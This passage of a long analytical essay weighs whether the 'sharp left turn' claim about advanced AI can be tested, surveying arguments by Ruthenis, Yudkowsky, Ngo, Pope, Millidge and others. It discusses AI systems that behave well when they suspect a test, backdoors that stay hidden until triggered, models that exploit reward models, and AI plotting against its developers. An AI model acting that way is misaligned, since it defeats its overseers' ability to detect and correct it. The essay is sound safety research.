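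The limit applies only to repeating the same kind of study. Suppose researchers run a new kind that would expose half of the turns the old kind would miss. The combined q is then 0.65, and the residual probability falls from 0.41 to about 0.26. Repeating the old study after the first result could never have lowered the probability by more than about two percentage points.

### What could justify a value of q?

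A failure can lie outside a study's reach even if the study included the mechanism behind it. The turn might happen only at a level of capability the study didn't reach, or the system might behave well whenever it suspects a test. (The 0.2 above covers an occasional unlucky miss, while q accounts for a system that passes every such test.) Suppose the chance is 0.75 that the studies included the mechanism, 0.5 that they reached the necessary capability, and 0.8 that the system doesn't hide the failure by detecting tests. Multiplied together, these give a q of 0.3. Proof that the studies had covered every mechanism that matters would raise q only to 0.4 and lower the residual probability only to about 0.38. In this example, the limited capability of the models studied is the larger obstacle.

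The figure for the mechanism is the hardest to defend, because part of it covers mechanisms nobody has thought of. The statistician George Barnard raised the general problem at a forum published in 1962, in remarks reprinted as *The “catch-all” factor* (2015). The probabilities of all possible hypotheses must add up to one, and he thought nobody could ever list them all. The usual remedy is to add a hypothesis meaning "none of the above". *The Appraisal of Theories* (Salmon, 1990) credits the philosopher Abner Shimony with naming it the catch-all.

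Salmon's astronomical example parallels the problem of testing the sharp left turn. Galileo saw the full set of phases of Venus, which the Copernican system implied and the Ptolemaic system ruled out. Tycho Brahe's system, in which the sun circles a stationary earth and the other planets circle the sun, also implied the phases. The observation therefore eliminated the Ptolemaic system without deciding between the other two, just as a reassuring study rules out a visible turn without deciding between the remaining possibilities.

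Salmon thought the worst difficulty was estimating how probable the evidence would be if the catch-all were true. He called this "utterly intractable" because it would require predicting the future course of science. The unsampled-mechanism objection partly avoids this problem, because today's studies would by definition miss a hidden turn. The remaining difficulty is choosing the hidden turn's prior weight, which is 0.35 in the example.

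Salmon avoids this problem by comparing stated theories only with each other, as Sober does, so that the catch-all cancels. The result shows only how those theories compare. Rowbottom points out in *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives* that doing better than the stated rivals is no sign of truth unless there is reason to think that no serious unstated rivals exist. Someone who wants to know how likely a sharp left turn is still has to decide how much weight to give unknown mechanisms.

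Shimony advised against giving the catch-all a number, according to Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*. Anyone who follows this advice can compare named possibilities but has no residual probability to report. Other parts of Shimony's work do constrain q. In *Vindication*, he defends the principle that a seriously proposed hypothesis should get a prior probability high enough that it could be accepted by the end of an investigation. A proposal is serious, roughly, if it was made in circumstances that have led to good guesses before. Byrnes's account of autonomous learning seems to qualify, which makes a q of 1 hard to defend. Shimony also warned against the opposite error. If unspecified suspicions can undermine every way of checking a hypothesis, then "we have let skepticism block the road to inquiry." He was writing about biased samples, but the warning also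 applies to a defender who sets q to 0 because of a mechanism that nobody can describe.

The philosopher John Earman, whose account Wenmackers and Romeijn discuss, pictured the catch-all as a well that supplies the starting probability of each new theory. This usefully constrains defenders who name one mechanism after another. Suppose the 0.35 consists of 0.2 for autonomous learning, 0.1 for AI systems improving AI systems, and 0.05 for everything unnamed. If alignment survived a conclusive test of autonomous learning, the claim would fall to 0.15 / 0.65, or about 0.23. If it then survived AI systems improving each other, the claim would fall to about 0.09. A defender who stays at 0.41 throughout is putting probability back into the catch-all. Earman disliked that later theories would get smaller and smaller shares, so that a truly revolutionary idea would start with almost no probability.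 Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid this by leaving the catch-all without a fixed size, but then nobody can say how much of it is left after a failure.

### Evidence from what people have failed to think of

The strongest general case for a low q comes from the philosopher of science Kyle Stanford. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), he argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that were about as well supported as the theories they accepted, and infers that today's scientists are probably doing the same. The physicist Pierre Duhem raised this worry much earlier. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, he noted that light might be a swarm of projectiles or a vibration in a medium, and asked whether it could be anything else. According to Salmon, both of those nineteenth-century theories faced problems that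 could not be overcome.

By analogy, the researchers who design scaling studies are unlikely to have thought of every process that could make AI systems far more capable. That seems right, and it is a good reason to keep q well below 1. It is a weaker argument for the sharp left turn as a whole, because people may also have failed to think of reasons why alignment would carry over, or of ways in which Soares's picture of capabilities and goals is mistaken. Stanford's induction lowers confidence in any theory about things nobody can yet observe, including the theory behind the turn, so it should lower p along with q.

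Dellsén accepts that some theories probably have rivals that nobody has found, but thinks this is more likely for some theories than for others. It depends on such things as how long scientists have accepted the theory and how their community is organised. A long, diligent search by many capable people makes it less likely that they missed something. Research on the alignment of large language models is only a few years old, so on this measure the chance that it has missed something important is high, though that chance should shrink as the field matures.

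Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) turned the same thought into a theorem in *The No Alternatives Argument*. Physicists trusted the Higgs mechanism for decades before they could test it, partly because nobody had found another way to account for the data. The proof treats the number of alternatives to a theory as unknown. If there are few, a search for them is more likely to fail, and the theory is more likely to be adequate, meaning that it fits all past and future observations. Given some modest further assumptions, a failed search therefore raises the probability that the theory is adequate, for anyone who isn't already certain that the number of alternatives is infinite.

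The relevant search here is for new ways to make AI more capable, which developers have strong commercial reasons to pursue. Suppose that, if the claim is true, q is 0.5 when no mechanisms remain to be discovered and 0.1 when some do. If the two cases are equally likely, q averages 0.3. Suppose too that a search is certain to fail in the first case and has a 0.6 chance of failing in the second. A failed search then raises the probability that none remain from 0.5 to about 0.63, and the average q from 0.3 to 0.35. That is a small gain, and developers' search has not in fact failed, since they now use reinforcement learning for reasoning as well as making models larger.

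Dawid and his colleagues themselves identify the argument's main weakness, which is that scientists may also fail to find alternatives because the problem is too hard for them. A failed search may support that explanation more than it supports the theory. If a search today would fail 95 per cent of the time even if mechanisms existed, the same failure moves q only from 0.3 to about 0.305. The argument's strength depends on what each person believed beforehand. Another philosopher, Tushar Menon, objected that it is significant only if those beliefs are implausibly arranged. Dawid replied, in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, that the beliefs it needs are reasonable in a successful research field.

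Scientists may fail to find alternatives to a theory because few exist or because they haven't been clever enough to find them. *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (Dawid, 2017) argues that the field's record can help distinguish the two. If similar theories in the field usually passed once someone could test them, there were probably few alternatives. Particle physics has such a record, but alignment research has hardly any, because few of its forecasts have yet been carried from one mechanism to another. Alignment researchers therefore can't rely on their failure to imagine trouble as evidence that there is none, although each new mechanism adds to the record.

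### Arguing about q

If two people both start at 0.5, but one has a q of 0.9 and the other a q of 0.1, enough reassuring studies will bring them to about 0.09 and 0.47. Neither has made a mistake, and more studies of the same kind won't bring them closer. People may also disagree about p, but the dispute over whether reassuring results count is almost entirely about q.

Shimony describes two honest investigators who read the same data differently because only one of them suspects a biased sample. He says they can often settle the disagreement by investigating the suspected bias separately. The same approach works for each of the hurdles that make up q. To find out how often tests miss a fault, researchers can plant faults and see whether standard studies find them. Canale's planted behaviour stayed hidden unless someone used the trigger, which is a reason for a lower q. To find out whether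 trends carry over from one mechanism to another, researchers can take an alignment trend measured before developers changed how they build models and check how well it forecast the models that came after. q should rise if the forecasts held up, and fall if the new models failed in ways that could not have been predicted from the old trend.

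## What do the claim's defenders say would change their minds?

Defenders of the sharp left turn claim can settle part of the argument over q by saying beforehand which results would lower their confidence. Several have tried, mostly because critics pressed them in online discussions. Some made advance predictions, while others only described what would surprise them. The second is a weaker commitment, because people can be surprised by a result and still keep their theory.

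### Ruthenis: safe models are not general intelligence

In *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, from December 2023, Thane Ruthenis answers people who treat well-behaved language models as evidence against pessimism about alignment. He accepts their evidence. He agrees that language models show no sign of a hidden planner working out how to deceive its operators, and he thinks their training can't produce one. But he concludes that language models are not on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad competence of a human being. His argument runs roughly as follows:

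1. Any system that is generally intelligent in the way humans are can plot in private and deceive others to get what it wants.
2. Language models can't do this, and more training of the same kind won't change that.
3. So language models are not generally intelligent, and more training of the same kind won't make them so.

An optimist can accept premise 2 and reason the other way. If language models do lead to general intelligence, then some general intelligences don't plot, and premise 1 is false. Both arguments are valid, so the dispute is over whether premise 1 has better support than the assumption that language models lead to AGI. Ruthenis supports premise 1 by pointing to humans, the only general intelligences anyone has seen, who have often become bitter enemies over small differences in values. He thinks studying language models may teach people as little about aligning an AGI as studying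 gorilla neurology would teach them about winning moral arguments with humans. He also puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that the current approach leads to AGI. That is a fair reply to people who take it for granted, but premise 1 needs support too, and his evidence for it comes from a single species, which is a small sample.

Ruthenis makes predictions that could fail. He expects that if developers made language models a thousand times larger with the same training setup, the models would not become agents or end the world, nor would they invent whole new fields or revolutionise technology. He thinks a single limit restricts both their danger and their ability, and he predicts that once developers find an approach that removes it, the old arguments for catastrophe will apply in full.

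Ruthenis made these predictions in advance, though without dates, and they commit him to more than the unsampled-mechanism objection requires. Someone who says only that language models are poor evidence about future systems doesn't have to predict how language models will behave. Ruthenis would be wrong if a larger model with the same training began to plot against its developers, or if such a model invented a new field and stayed harmless.

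The weak point is the phrase "the same training setup", which is vague. One commenter thought that language models might reason like an AGI if programmers wrapped them in ordinary code that organised their thinking. Ruthenis replied that this wouldn't work with a standard language model, and that any more complex arrangement that did work would no longer count as just a language model. Another commenter asked whether a model still counts after training on human ratings of its answers, or after reinforcement learning on its written reasoning. The post doesn't settle this, although developers use both methods. Ruthenis also worries that the vagueness could mislead optimists. They might correctly conclude that their systems are safe, later make a small change to the design, and not notice that their reasons no longer hold.

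His later post *A Bear Case* (2025) removes some of this vagueness by claiming more broadly that none of the known ways of improving AI is enough to reach AGI. He wrote that he was not fully committed to this claim and was still watching for progress in agents and in models that use more computing time on each answer. A system that reached AGI by any method known in early 2025 would refute the claim, whether or not people still called it a language model.

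### A test that would change his mind

Under the 2023 post, a commenter asked Ruthenis what concrete result would come closest to changing his mind. Ruthenis described an AI that is asked to write analytical software and, partway through, runs into a mathematical problem that nobody has solved. It recognises the problem instead of inventing an answer or borrowing a method that doesn't fit. It derives new theory, deals with further problems as they arise, and ideally designs experiments to check its work. The finished software depends on the new mathematics and works about as well as a human programmer's.

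Ruthenis added conditions to rule out flukes. AIs would have to do this often, without much help or tailoring from people, and in most fields, apart from a list of exceptions. They would also have to resemble today's systems and keep the safety properties that he credits to language models. He said AIs that met these conditions would be "significant evidence against my model".

The commenter objected that very few living people could pass such a test unaided, and compared it to asking whether an AI can write a symphony. Another pointed out that small successes come before large ones, and private results before public ones, so Ruthenis would change his mind late. Ruthenis was unhappy with the high bar but thought the subject required it, because on his theory real generality and danger arrive together, and a system that falls short of generality shows little about either. But an AI that recognises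 an unsolved problem and makes some progress on it is more likely to appear if language models lead to AGI than if they don't, so seeing one should shift his view slightly before any AI passes the whole test.

The same commenter then asked for something testable now. Ruthenis relies on humans as proof that general intelligence exists, so his theory should imply something about how people think. The commenter suggested scanning people's brains while they worked on the different parts of the software task. If a single general process handles all the parts, the scans should resemble each other more than if, as the rival view holds, intelligence is a large collection of learned habits. Ruthenis answered that something like this might work, but he wasn't sure how to make it precise.

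Another commenter linked to a report about blind children who gained sight. Ruthenis couldn't see the relevance, but said that when he read the headline, he had expected the children to connect sight with their other senses after just a few examples. Someone replied that they needed far more experience than that, including many nights of sleep, though less than infants need. Nobody had agreed beforehand that the children would test his theory, so his wrong guess is weak evidence against it. Ruthenis also said that debating what would count as evidence felt like "too-meta fake work" compared with looking for some.

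### Greenblatt, Turner and the case for small updates

The alignment researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputed the idea that ability and danger share one limit. A language model produces text in small pieces, each requiring one run through its network, called a forward pass. Greenblatt estimated a roughly 15 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate research and development while a single forward pass remains too weak for serious planning. Such a system would have to plan in written text, which people could read. He wrote that if capable agents with weak forward passes appeared, people should raise their estimate of that chance.

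Ruthenis replied that the idea of a system that can automate all research but can't reason about consequences is incoherent. Greenblatt largely agreed, but the system he imagines does reason about consequences, and does so where people can read it. Such a system would still count against Ruthenis's view, since he warned of an AGI with a schemer hidden deep inside it. Greenblatt's scenario also gives researchers two things to measure now: how much a model can plan without writing anything down, and whether its written reasoning is what produces its answer. A commenter who sided with Ruthenis agreed that reliable, readable reasoning would put developers in a good position, but thought developers weren't on course to get it by default.

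Greenblatt also called the post's title an overstatement. He thought that careful experiments on current models, such as deliberately building a misaligned model to study, could produce significant evidence. He would have accepted the narrower claim that the good behaviour of ordinary chatbots is little evidence about catastrophic misalignment in stronger systems. Ruthenis conceded that he may have wanted an eye-catching title. He restated his main point as the claim that a current model's forward pass doesn't necessarily include everything that would matter in an AGI's thinking. That claim is much easier to defend, but it leaves open how much we can learn from current models, so it gives no reason to set q near 0.

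Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, asked where Ruthenis got his confidence about the inner workings of systems that don't exist. He argued that an analogy supports a conclusion only if the same causes operate on both sides. An analogue computer can simulate a spring because roughly the same equations describe both, but nobody has shown that the process that gives humans private goals would also operate in an AI. He added that someone could as easily generalise from the fact that humans tend to care about each other and haven't destroyed the world. Ruthenis answered that nobody yet understands general intelligence well enough to settle which human traits come with it. He and Turner agree on that, and this lack of understanding weakens premise 1 as much as it weakens the optimists' case. Turner is not an optimist himself, and put the chance of a huge catastrophe on the current course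 at 5 to 15 per cent.

Another participant wanted Ruthenis to change his mind gradually. He argued that people who feared an alien invasion could take some comfort if scientists captured an animal from the aliens' planet, as clever as a chimpanzee, and made it as easy to direct as a language model. Ruthenis compared this to a tribe that adopts a friendly puppy from a nearby city and concludes that the city's rulers mean no harm. The participant answered that language models do economically useful work that no puppy could, and still have no apparent goals of their own. He thought this evidence favoured, by between 1.5 to 1 and 2 to 1, the view that AI can greatly speed up science without pursuing goals dangerously. Someone who gave that view a 50 per cent chance would then move to between 60 and 67 per cent. He asked when Ruthenis would start to change his mind, if he hadn't already.

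### Yudkowsky under questioning

In late 2021 MIRI published transcripts of discussions between Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI. In one, they discuss GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released the year before. Dario Amodei, who had led work on GPT-3, expected scaling to go far. Yudkowsky conceded that the model was some evidence for Amodei's view, because Amodei had made something like an advance prediction about it. It did not persuade Yudkowsky that developers could reach human-level performance just by enlarging the same design to 300 trillion parameters. Ngo asked whether he had made any advance predictions between 2008 and 2015 about what AI would be able to do before AGI. Yudkowsky answered "not especially that come to mind", and said that his model of the future didn't imply that he should know such things.

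He did say in advance what would surprise him. He was "pretty sure" that GPT-4 would not produce sound and correct scientific papers, and mostly thought the same of a GPT-5 that differed from GPT-3 only in size and amount of training. He was less sure that nobody would find a way within five years to get such papers from systems he regarded as shallow, meaning that they recombine patterns without deeper thought. If someone did, he would suspect that the system had picked up something deep along the way. Like Ruthenis, he would then reclassify the system and keep his view of what dangerous ability requires.

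Ngo ran into the same problem when he looked for a test. He pointed out that Yudkowsky's view is compatible with a narrow AI writing papers that reviewers like, because Yudkowsky doesn't trust the reviewers. That distrust is defensible, but it rules out one of the few measures that both sides could have used. In a comment in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Yudkowsky says he is "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, before the world ends. He is not fine with an AI designing molecular machines that proteins could assemble, which he considers a different order of problem. So harmless AI-designed nanotechnology would count against his view, but such a proof wouldn't.

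In another of these discussions, Ngo and Yudkowsky argue about expected utility theory, which underlies Yudkowsky's pessimism. The theory describes an agent that assigns a value to each possible outcome, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, and picks the action with the highest total. Yudkowsky thinks powerful minds will work approximately this way because getting results requires it. Ngo asks what the theory has successfully predicted. He says it would be strange if a theory with such strong implications for things nobody can yet check had none for things people can check.

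Yudkowsky predicted that if developers train a large network until it solves many novel problems, it will tend to weigh outcomes by value and probability and divide limited resources between its plans accordingly. Researchers could test this on systems well short of a superintelligence, though he didn't say how many novel problems are enough. But Ngo wanted predictions that had already come true. Yudkowsky answered that the theory's successful predictions look too obvious to impress anyone, such as that people want some things more than others and act on what they expect to happen. He said he would love to have detailed predictions that experiments had confirmed, but implied that this was unrealistic. He also said that natural selection and human beings are the only two major examples anyone has of general problem-solving.

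Ngo replied that people easily overrate how well an elegant theory fits facts they already know, and that advance predictions are almost the only reliable protection against this. In the comments, he added that Yudkowsky may be entitled to trust his own intuitions, but that outside observers can't examine those intuitions and so need other evidence that the intuitions are accurate. He seems right to me about outsiders.

 

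John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, took up the challenge with a prediction about bacteria. A bacterium can often turn substance A into B and also B back into A, depending on what its surroundings supply, but running both reactions at once would waste energy. Utility theory implies that at any given time researchers can assign a value to each substance, and to energy, such that the cell suppresses every reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. Suppose that turning B into A uses one unit of energy and turning A into B uses none. If a, b and e are the values of A, B and the unit of energy, the first reaction gains a − b − e and the second gains b − a. The gains add up to −e, so at least one is negative whatever a and b are, and the cell should suppress that reaction. Wentworth extended this to thousands of reactions, where the prediction is much less obvious.

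He had seen no results on this, so it was an advance prediction. When a commenter complained that he seemed to leave himself a way out, he said that an apparent exception should lead biologists to some useful function they had overlooked, and that if they found none, it would be a big strike against the theory. This is the Neptune kind of repair, since it gives people a place to look. But a successful prediction would be little evidence for the sharp left turn, because someone who expects alignment to keep pace with capability can also believe that evolution made bacteria efficient. The result has about the same probability on both views.

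Yudkowsky's earlier arguments about rapid progress focused on AI that improves itself, but deep learning then produced powerful systems without self-improvement. In a discussion with Ngo, Yudkowsky said his argument was still correct about self-improvement, but something else had happened first. Ngo thought that anyone who had known in 2008 that a surprising revolution was coming should have been less confident that self-improvement was the key to understanding AI risk. By the same reasoning, a defender who expects another new mechanism should be less confident that present theories of its dangers will apply to it. Yudkowsky accepted that another surprise was possible, but saw no reason to expect it to be a helpful one.

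### Forecasts and bets

Yudkowsky made his boldest forecast in the 2021 dialogues when asked about a world that had gone through a century's worth of change in a decade. He said he expected AGI to kill everyone before self-driving cars were commercialised. Driverless taxis already carried paying passengers in Phoenix at the time, so he presumably meant commercial use on a larger scale. The forecast compares the arrival of AGI with the spread of a heavily regulated product, so its failure would show that he misjudged the pace of one or the other, but not whether alignment survives a jump in capability.

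The best-known settled bet has the same limitation. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expects AI progress to be more gradual, had joined the debate to get Yudkowsky's predictions on record. They bet on whether an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8 per cent and Yudkowsky above 16. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-level scores. Because Yudkowsky had thought this at least twice as likely as Christiano did, it should at least double the odds on his model against Christiano's. But those models were about how fast and how smoothly AI would improve, so Christiano could lose the bet and still be right that alignment will hold, and Yudkowsky had already said that mathematics was not the ability that worried him.

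In 2008 Yudkowsky argued with the economist Robin Hanson over whether an AI might leap far ahead of everything else within weeks or hours. Along the way, both made predictions about what would happen before superintelligence. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* grades these predictions and concludes that Hanson probably did a little better. That is a mild reason to discount Yudkowsky's general picture of AI, though the debate's central question remains open.

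### What would refute Byrnes's version

Byrnes's account of autonomous learning is easier to test than Ruthenis's or Yudkowsky's, because observers can check whether a system learns the way Byrnes describes without first deciding whether it is generally intelligent, deep or dangerous.

Two kinds of result would count against the claim that autonomous learning is the missing ingredient of a sharp left turn. First, AI systems might start doing open-ended research without it, by growing larger or practising on more tasks set by people. That would show that the decisive gains can come from familiar mechanisms. Second, systems might learn autonomously and stay aligned. Byrnes would then be right about capability, but the forecast of broken alignment would be wrong.

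The second kind of result could come in degrees. Suppose a laboratory lets copies of one system learn on their own for a day, a week, a month and three months, then measures each copy's alignment. If this learning weakens the effect of the original training, the scores should fall as the time increases. If they stay flat while capability climbs, the claim loses some support, even though no copy is close to superhuman. Network size couldn't explain that result, because all the copies would start with the same network.

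### Which conditions could come before the turn?

A condition for changing their minds is useful only if it can be met while people can still act on the result. The table sorts the main conditions by that standard.

| Who and when | What would count against them | Advance prediction? | Could it happen before the turn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruthenis, 2023 | A much larger model with the same training plots, or invents a new field and stays harmless | Yes, undated | Yes |
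| Ruthenis, 2023 | Systems like today's regularly create new mathematics for ordinary projects and stay safe | Yes, undated | Yes, if people agree on what counts as "like today's" |
| Yudkowsky, 2021 | GPT-4 or a larger GPT-5 writes sound, correct scientific papers | Yes, tied to named models | Yes |
| Yudkowsky, 2021 | Networks that solve many novel problems don't weigh outcomes by value and probability | Yes, without a threshold | Yes |
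| Yudkowsky, 2021 | Shallow AI designs advanced nanotechnology and remains harmless | No, only a surprise | Probably not safely |
| Wentworth, 2021 | Bacteria waste resources for no reason that anyone can find | Yes | Yes, but it hardly bears on the turn |
| Byrnes, 2025 | Systems learn autonomously, become far more capable and stay aligned | No, it follows from his description | In weaker systems |

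Most of the conditions that could be met early concern capability. They test the premise that the decisive gains will come from an unstudied mechanism, not the forecast about alignment. Meeting them can still matter a great deal. For example, a defender with a p of 0.5 and a q of 0.1 has a residual probability of about 0.47. If systems like today's then pass Ruthenis's test, the defender might raise q to 0.6, which would lower the residual probability to about 0.29. The results of the studies would be the same, but the defender would have less reason to discount them.

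The conditions about alignment are harder to meet early because defenders can expect a threshold. Yudkowsky told Ngo that complicated systems often contain thresholds as well as smooth changes, and that the history of AI will probably have some that nobody foresaw. Ngo answered that people will fill in for whatever AI systems can't yet do, which should make the effects of AI more gradual than the rise of human culture was. His point concerns AI's effects on the world and doesn't show that a system's goals would change gradually. If a defender expects a threshold, unchanged alignment scores over three months of autonomous learning would be only weak evidence against the claim. The defender could still say roughly how much learning, or which abilities, would put a system past the threshold. Of the conditions in the table, only the one about nanotechnology comes close to specifying this, and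 nobody could safely build the system it describes as a test.

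## What do critics count as evidence against it?

Critics of the sharp left turn tend to attack the support for it, and few claim to have an experiment that refutes it. They start with the comparison to human evolution. Evolution favoured those of our ancestors who left the most descendants, and for millions of years their abilities grew slowly. Then, with little further change to their brains, humans built farms, cities and rockets. They also invented contraception, which works against what evolution had favoured. Defenders see this as a case in which capability grew rapidly and alignment failed. Nobody has a second such case, so a critic who can explain this one away removes much of the claim's support.

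### The analogy with human evolution

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, which won first prize in a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, the AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023) argues that the human leap had a cause that AI development lacks. An animal learns throughout its life, but nearly everything it has learned dies with it. Pope estimates that a human brain makes about 1.2 billion learning steps in a twenty-year generation, while evolution makes one. Once culture let people pass on even a ten-thousandth of what they learned, he argues, human knowledge grew about 100,000 times faster than it had through evolution. On this account, the leap happened because people began to pass on some of what they learned, not because their brains suddenly became much better at learning.

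Pope thinks AI developers have no comparable reserve to tap, because they already put most of their computing power into one large model instead of millions of small ones that they then delete. To repeat evolution's leap, a developer would have to set up a second learning process inside the first, give it a goal unrelated to human values, use billions of times more computation on it than on the outer process, and never intervene. He compares evolution to a car maker that uses landmines as hubcaps, and argues that other car makers can learn nothing from its explosions. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Kraus (2025) similarly argues that evolution had no engineers who could pause it, run tests and make changes.

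Pope makes a similar argument about contraception. Modern people learned from birth in modern surroundings, so in machine-learning terms they are a different training run from their ancestors, rather than a finished product that evolution moved to a new environment. Their use of contraception is therefore evidence that different training produces different behaviour, not that a trained system will change its behaviour when it meets something unfamiliar.

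The writer Zvi Mowshowitz disputes most of this in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. He takes no comfort from the idea that everything depends on the details of training, because developers will keep training new systems on new data with new methods. Pope himself says AI could still advance very fast if AIs did AI research or sought out new training data for themselves. Mowshowitz thinks both closely resemble what humans did when they began to teach each other. Pope sees some resemblance but expects a smaller leap, because neither process would suddenly release a learner many orders of magnitude faster than anything before it. Mowshowitz replies that an AI as good as a human researcher, running at machine speed in many copies, might do just that.

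His best argument is about evidence in general. If human abilities had grown steadily over millions of years, and people had mostly tried to have as many descendants as possible, that would have been a reason to worry less about AI, so what actually happened must be a reason to worry at least a little more. This reasoning is correct, but the size of the effect depends on how much someone trusts Pope's explanation. Suppose that if Pope is right, the human leap had a probability of 0.9 whether or not AI will take a sharp left turn. Suppose that if he is wrong, it had a probability of 0.9 if a turn is coming and 0.3 if not. Someone who is 80 per cent sure of Pope's explanation then gives the leap a probability of 0.9 if a turn is coming and 0.78 if not (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3). The human example would raise that person's probability of a turn from 50 per cent to about 54, while someone who rejected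 Pope's explanation entirely would go from 50 to 75. So the title of Pope's essay slightly overstates his case, but if he is probably right about the cause, the analogy with human evolution deserves far less weight than its defenders give it.

One weak point in the explanation, raised by a critic, is that evolution had found ways around the genetic bottleneck many times before humans. Pope answered that those older channels gave each generation a fixed advantage over what its genes alone provided, whereas human culture could carry more and more, so the gains accumulated. By this account, the important question is whether a learner can keep adding to what it passes on. Today's developers may have no wasted learning to recover, but an AI that permanently kept what it worked out over months would have a growing channel of its own, which is close to Byrnes's autonomous learning. In *“Sharp Left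 Turn” discourse*, Byrnes cites humans mainly to show that such learning is possible in any subject, and his argument doesn't require the change to be instantaneous. He would bet on a transition more gradual than a single training run, perhaps lasting a couple of years, and expects people to squander that time.

Even if Pope is completely right, his argument removes a reason to believe in the turn without showing that it won't happen. Soares's main argument, that nothing pulls a system's goals into line as its abilities grow, doesn't depend on evolution. Pope looks to AI development for evidence against the turn itself. He lists eight alignment techniques, such as training on human ratings of answers, and eleven recent advances in capability, such as better rules for matching a model's size to its training data, or letting it look up text while it writes. He expects none of the 88 pairings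 to produce "catastrophic interference", meaning that an advance makes a technique useless. He thinks developers may have to retune a technique, but that ordinary engineering should be enough. His main exception is methods that depend on the details of a network's internal structure, which may stop working when the design changes.

Anyone can check this by choosing an alignment technique and a capability advance at random and measuring whether the advance weakens the technique. Pope urged researchers to start doing so. If the techniques hold up, the turn should seem somewhat less probable. Mowshowitz objects that they have held across systems of roughly similar ability, and he expects them to break when ability rises well beyond that.

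Pope is more worried about AIs that repeatedly refine their own training data, because a model gets its values mostly from its data and the feedback could move it away from human values. He thinks the risk is manageable. The self-distillation experiments described earlier, in which larger models picked up more misalignment from signals they had generated themselves, suggest he was right to single out this process. Zershaaneh Qureshi warns, in the introduction to an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans, that removing a misaligned model's visibly bad outputs may not make the rest safe to train on, because unwanted traits can survive in subtler patterns and stay hidden until something triggers them.

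### Is judging easier than doing?

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues the reverse of Soares's claim in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). When developers train a language model on human preferences, they often use a *reward model*, a network that scores the main model's answers. Millidge draws on another paper's conjecture that reward models usually generalise better than the models they score. He thinks this holds widely, and that it is easier to judge whether an outcome is good than to bring it about.

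One critic argues that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about. Reward models are often a small addition to a large network, and they seem to work without much training. A cautious judge can treat anything unfamiliar as bad, while someone who has to act must handle uncertainty precisely. Checking a proof is easier than finding one. People, he argues, seldom mistake a bad outcome for a good one but constantly fail to get the outcomes they want. Young children know what they want well before they can get it.

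If Millidge is right, a model's judgement should decline less than its skill as tasks become less familiar. A larger decline in judgement than in skill would count against him. For example, he would expect a pattern in which the model's success rate might fall from 90 to 50 per cent, while the share of outcomes it judges correctly falls only from 95 to 85 per cent.

Neither pattern would tell us much about the sharp left turn, though, because Soares never predicted that AI systems would misunderstand human values. His fictional OpenMind systems could answer moral questions. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* makes the same distinction. It agrees that training favours simple solutions and that this helps intelligent behaviour carry over to new situations, but denies that it helps aligned behaviour as much. On this view, the main obstacle isn't that models misunderstand what their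 supervisors want.

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of chatbots that have encouraged delusions in vulnerable users, yet recognise that such behaviour is harmful when asked about it in the abstract. Yudkowsky and Soares admit they can only speculate about why. The model might lose access to that knowledge six hours into a conversation, or it might have goals other than being friendly.

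Millidge's example of children has the same gap. A child who knows what it wants resembles an AI that knows its own goals, which nobody doubts is possible. Getting a child to share its parents' values is harder. Checking a solution is also easier than finding one only if somebody can check it. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky and Soares claim people can't tell which proposed solutions to the alignment problem are right, and calls this claim rather bold.

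Millidge says he doesn't fully understand how to instil values in a system that learns partly by trial and error, and he warns that a powerful model trained against a much weaker reward model may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. This warning suggests a better test of his view than questions about ethics. Researchers could train models of increasing ability against the same reward model and measure how often they earn high scores for answers that people would reject. If that rate rose quickly as the gap in ability widened, good judgement would not be protecting alignment.

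### The charge that the theory explains everything afterwards

Matthew Barnett, who had already pressed MIRI for predictions about the years before a catastrophe, renewed the complaint in November 2025 with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, so they have a commercial interest in the question. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares's whole argument about human extinction, which covers more than the sharp left turn.

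Barnett and his colleagues agree that it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof, but they will believe forecasts about one only if the underlying theory has evidence in its favour. They call a theory of deep learning "functionally unfalsifiable" if it predicts nothing testable about earlier systems. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee the rise of language models or how easy it would be to make AI with today's language ability behave in a friendly way. When evidence seemed to go against their theory, Yudkowsky and Soares replied that it had always allowed for this. Barnett and his colleagues aren't sure whether the two reinterpreted their old claims or the claims had always been vague enough to fit anything.

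The record, including Yudkowsky's answers to Ngo, partly supports this. In 2022 Soares allowed for good behaviour before the turn, so the friendly chatbots of 2025 didn't require him to revise his view. But when he made that allowance, developers were already training language models to follow instructions.

Barnett and colleagues also argue that millions of people use AI every day, in situations unlike anything in its training, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone, although Yudkowsky and Soares's theory "would most naturally predict" that they would. A theory that predicted such plots would be falsifiable, and the evidence so far would count heavily against it. This objection is compatible with the complaint that the theory can't be tested only if each applies to a different version, a bold one that predicts plots now and is false, and a cautious one that can't be checked.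 Yudkowsky and Soares don't hold the bold version. They expect an AI to turn on people once it is strong enough to win, and whether such a sharp dividing line exists is a separate dispute.

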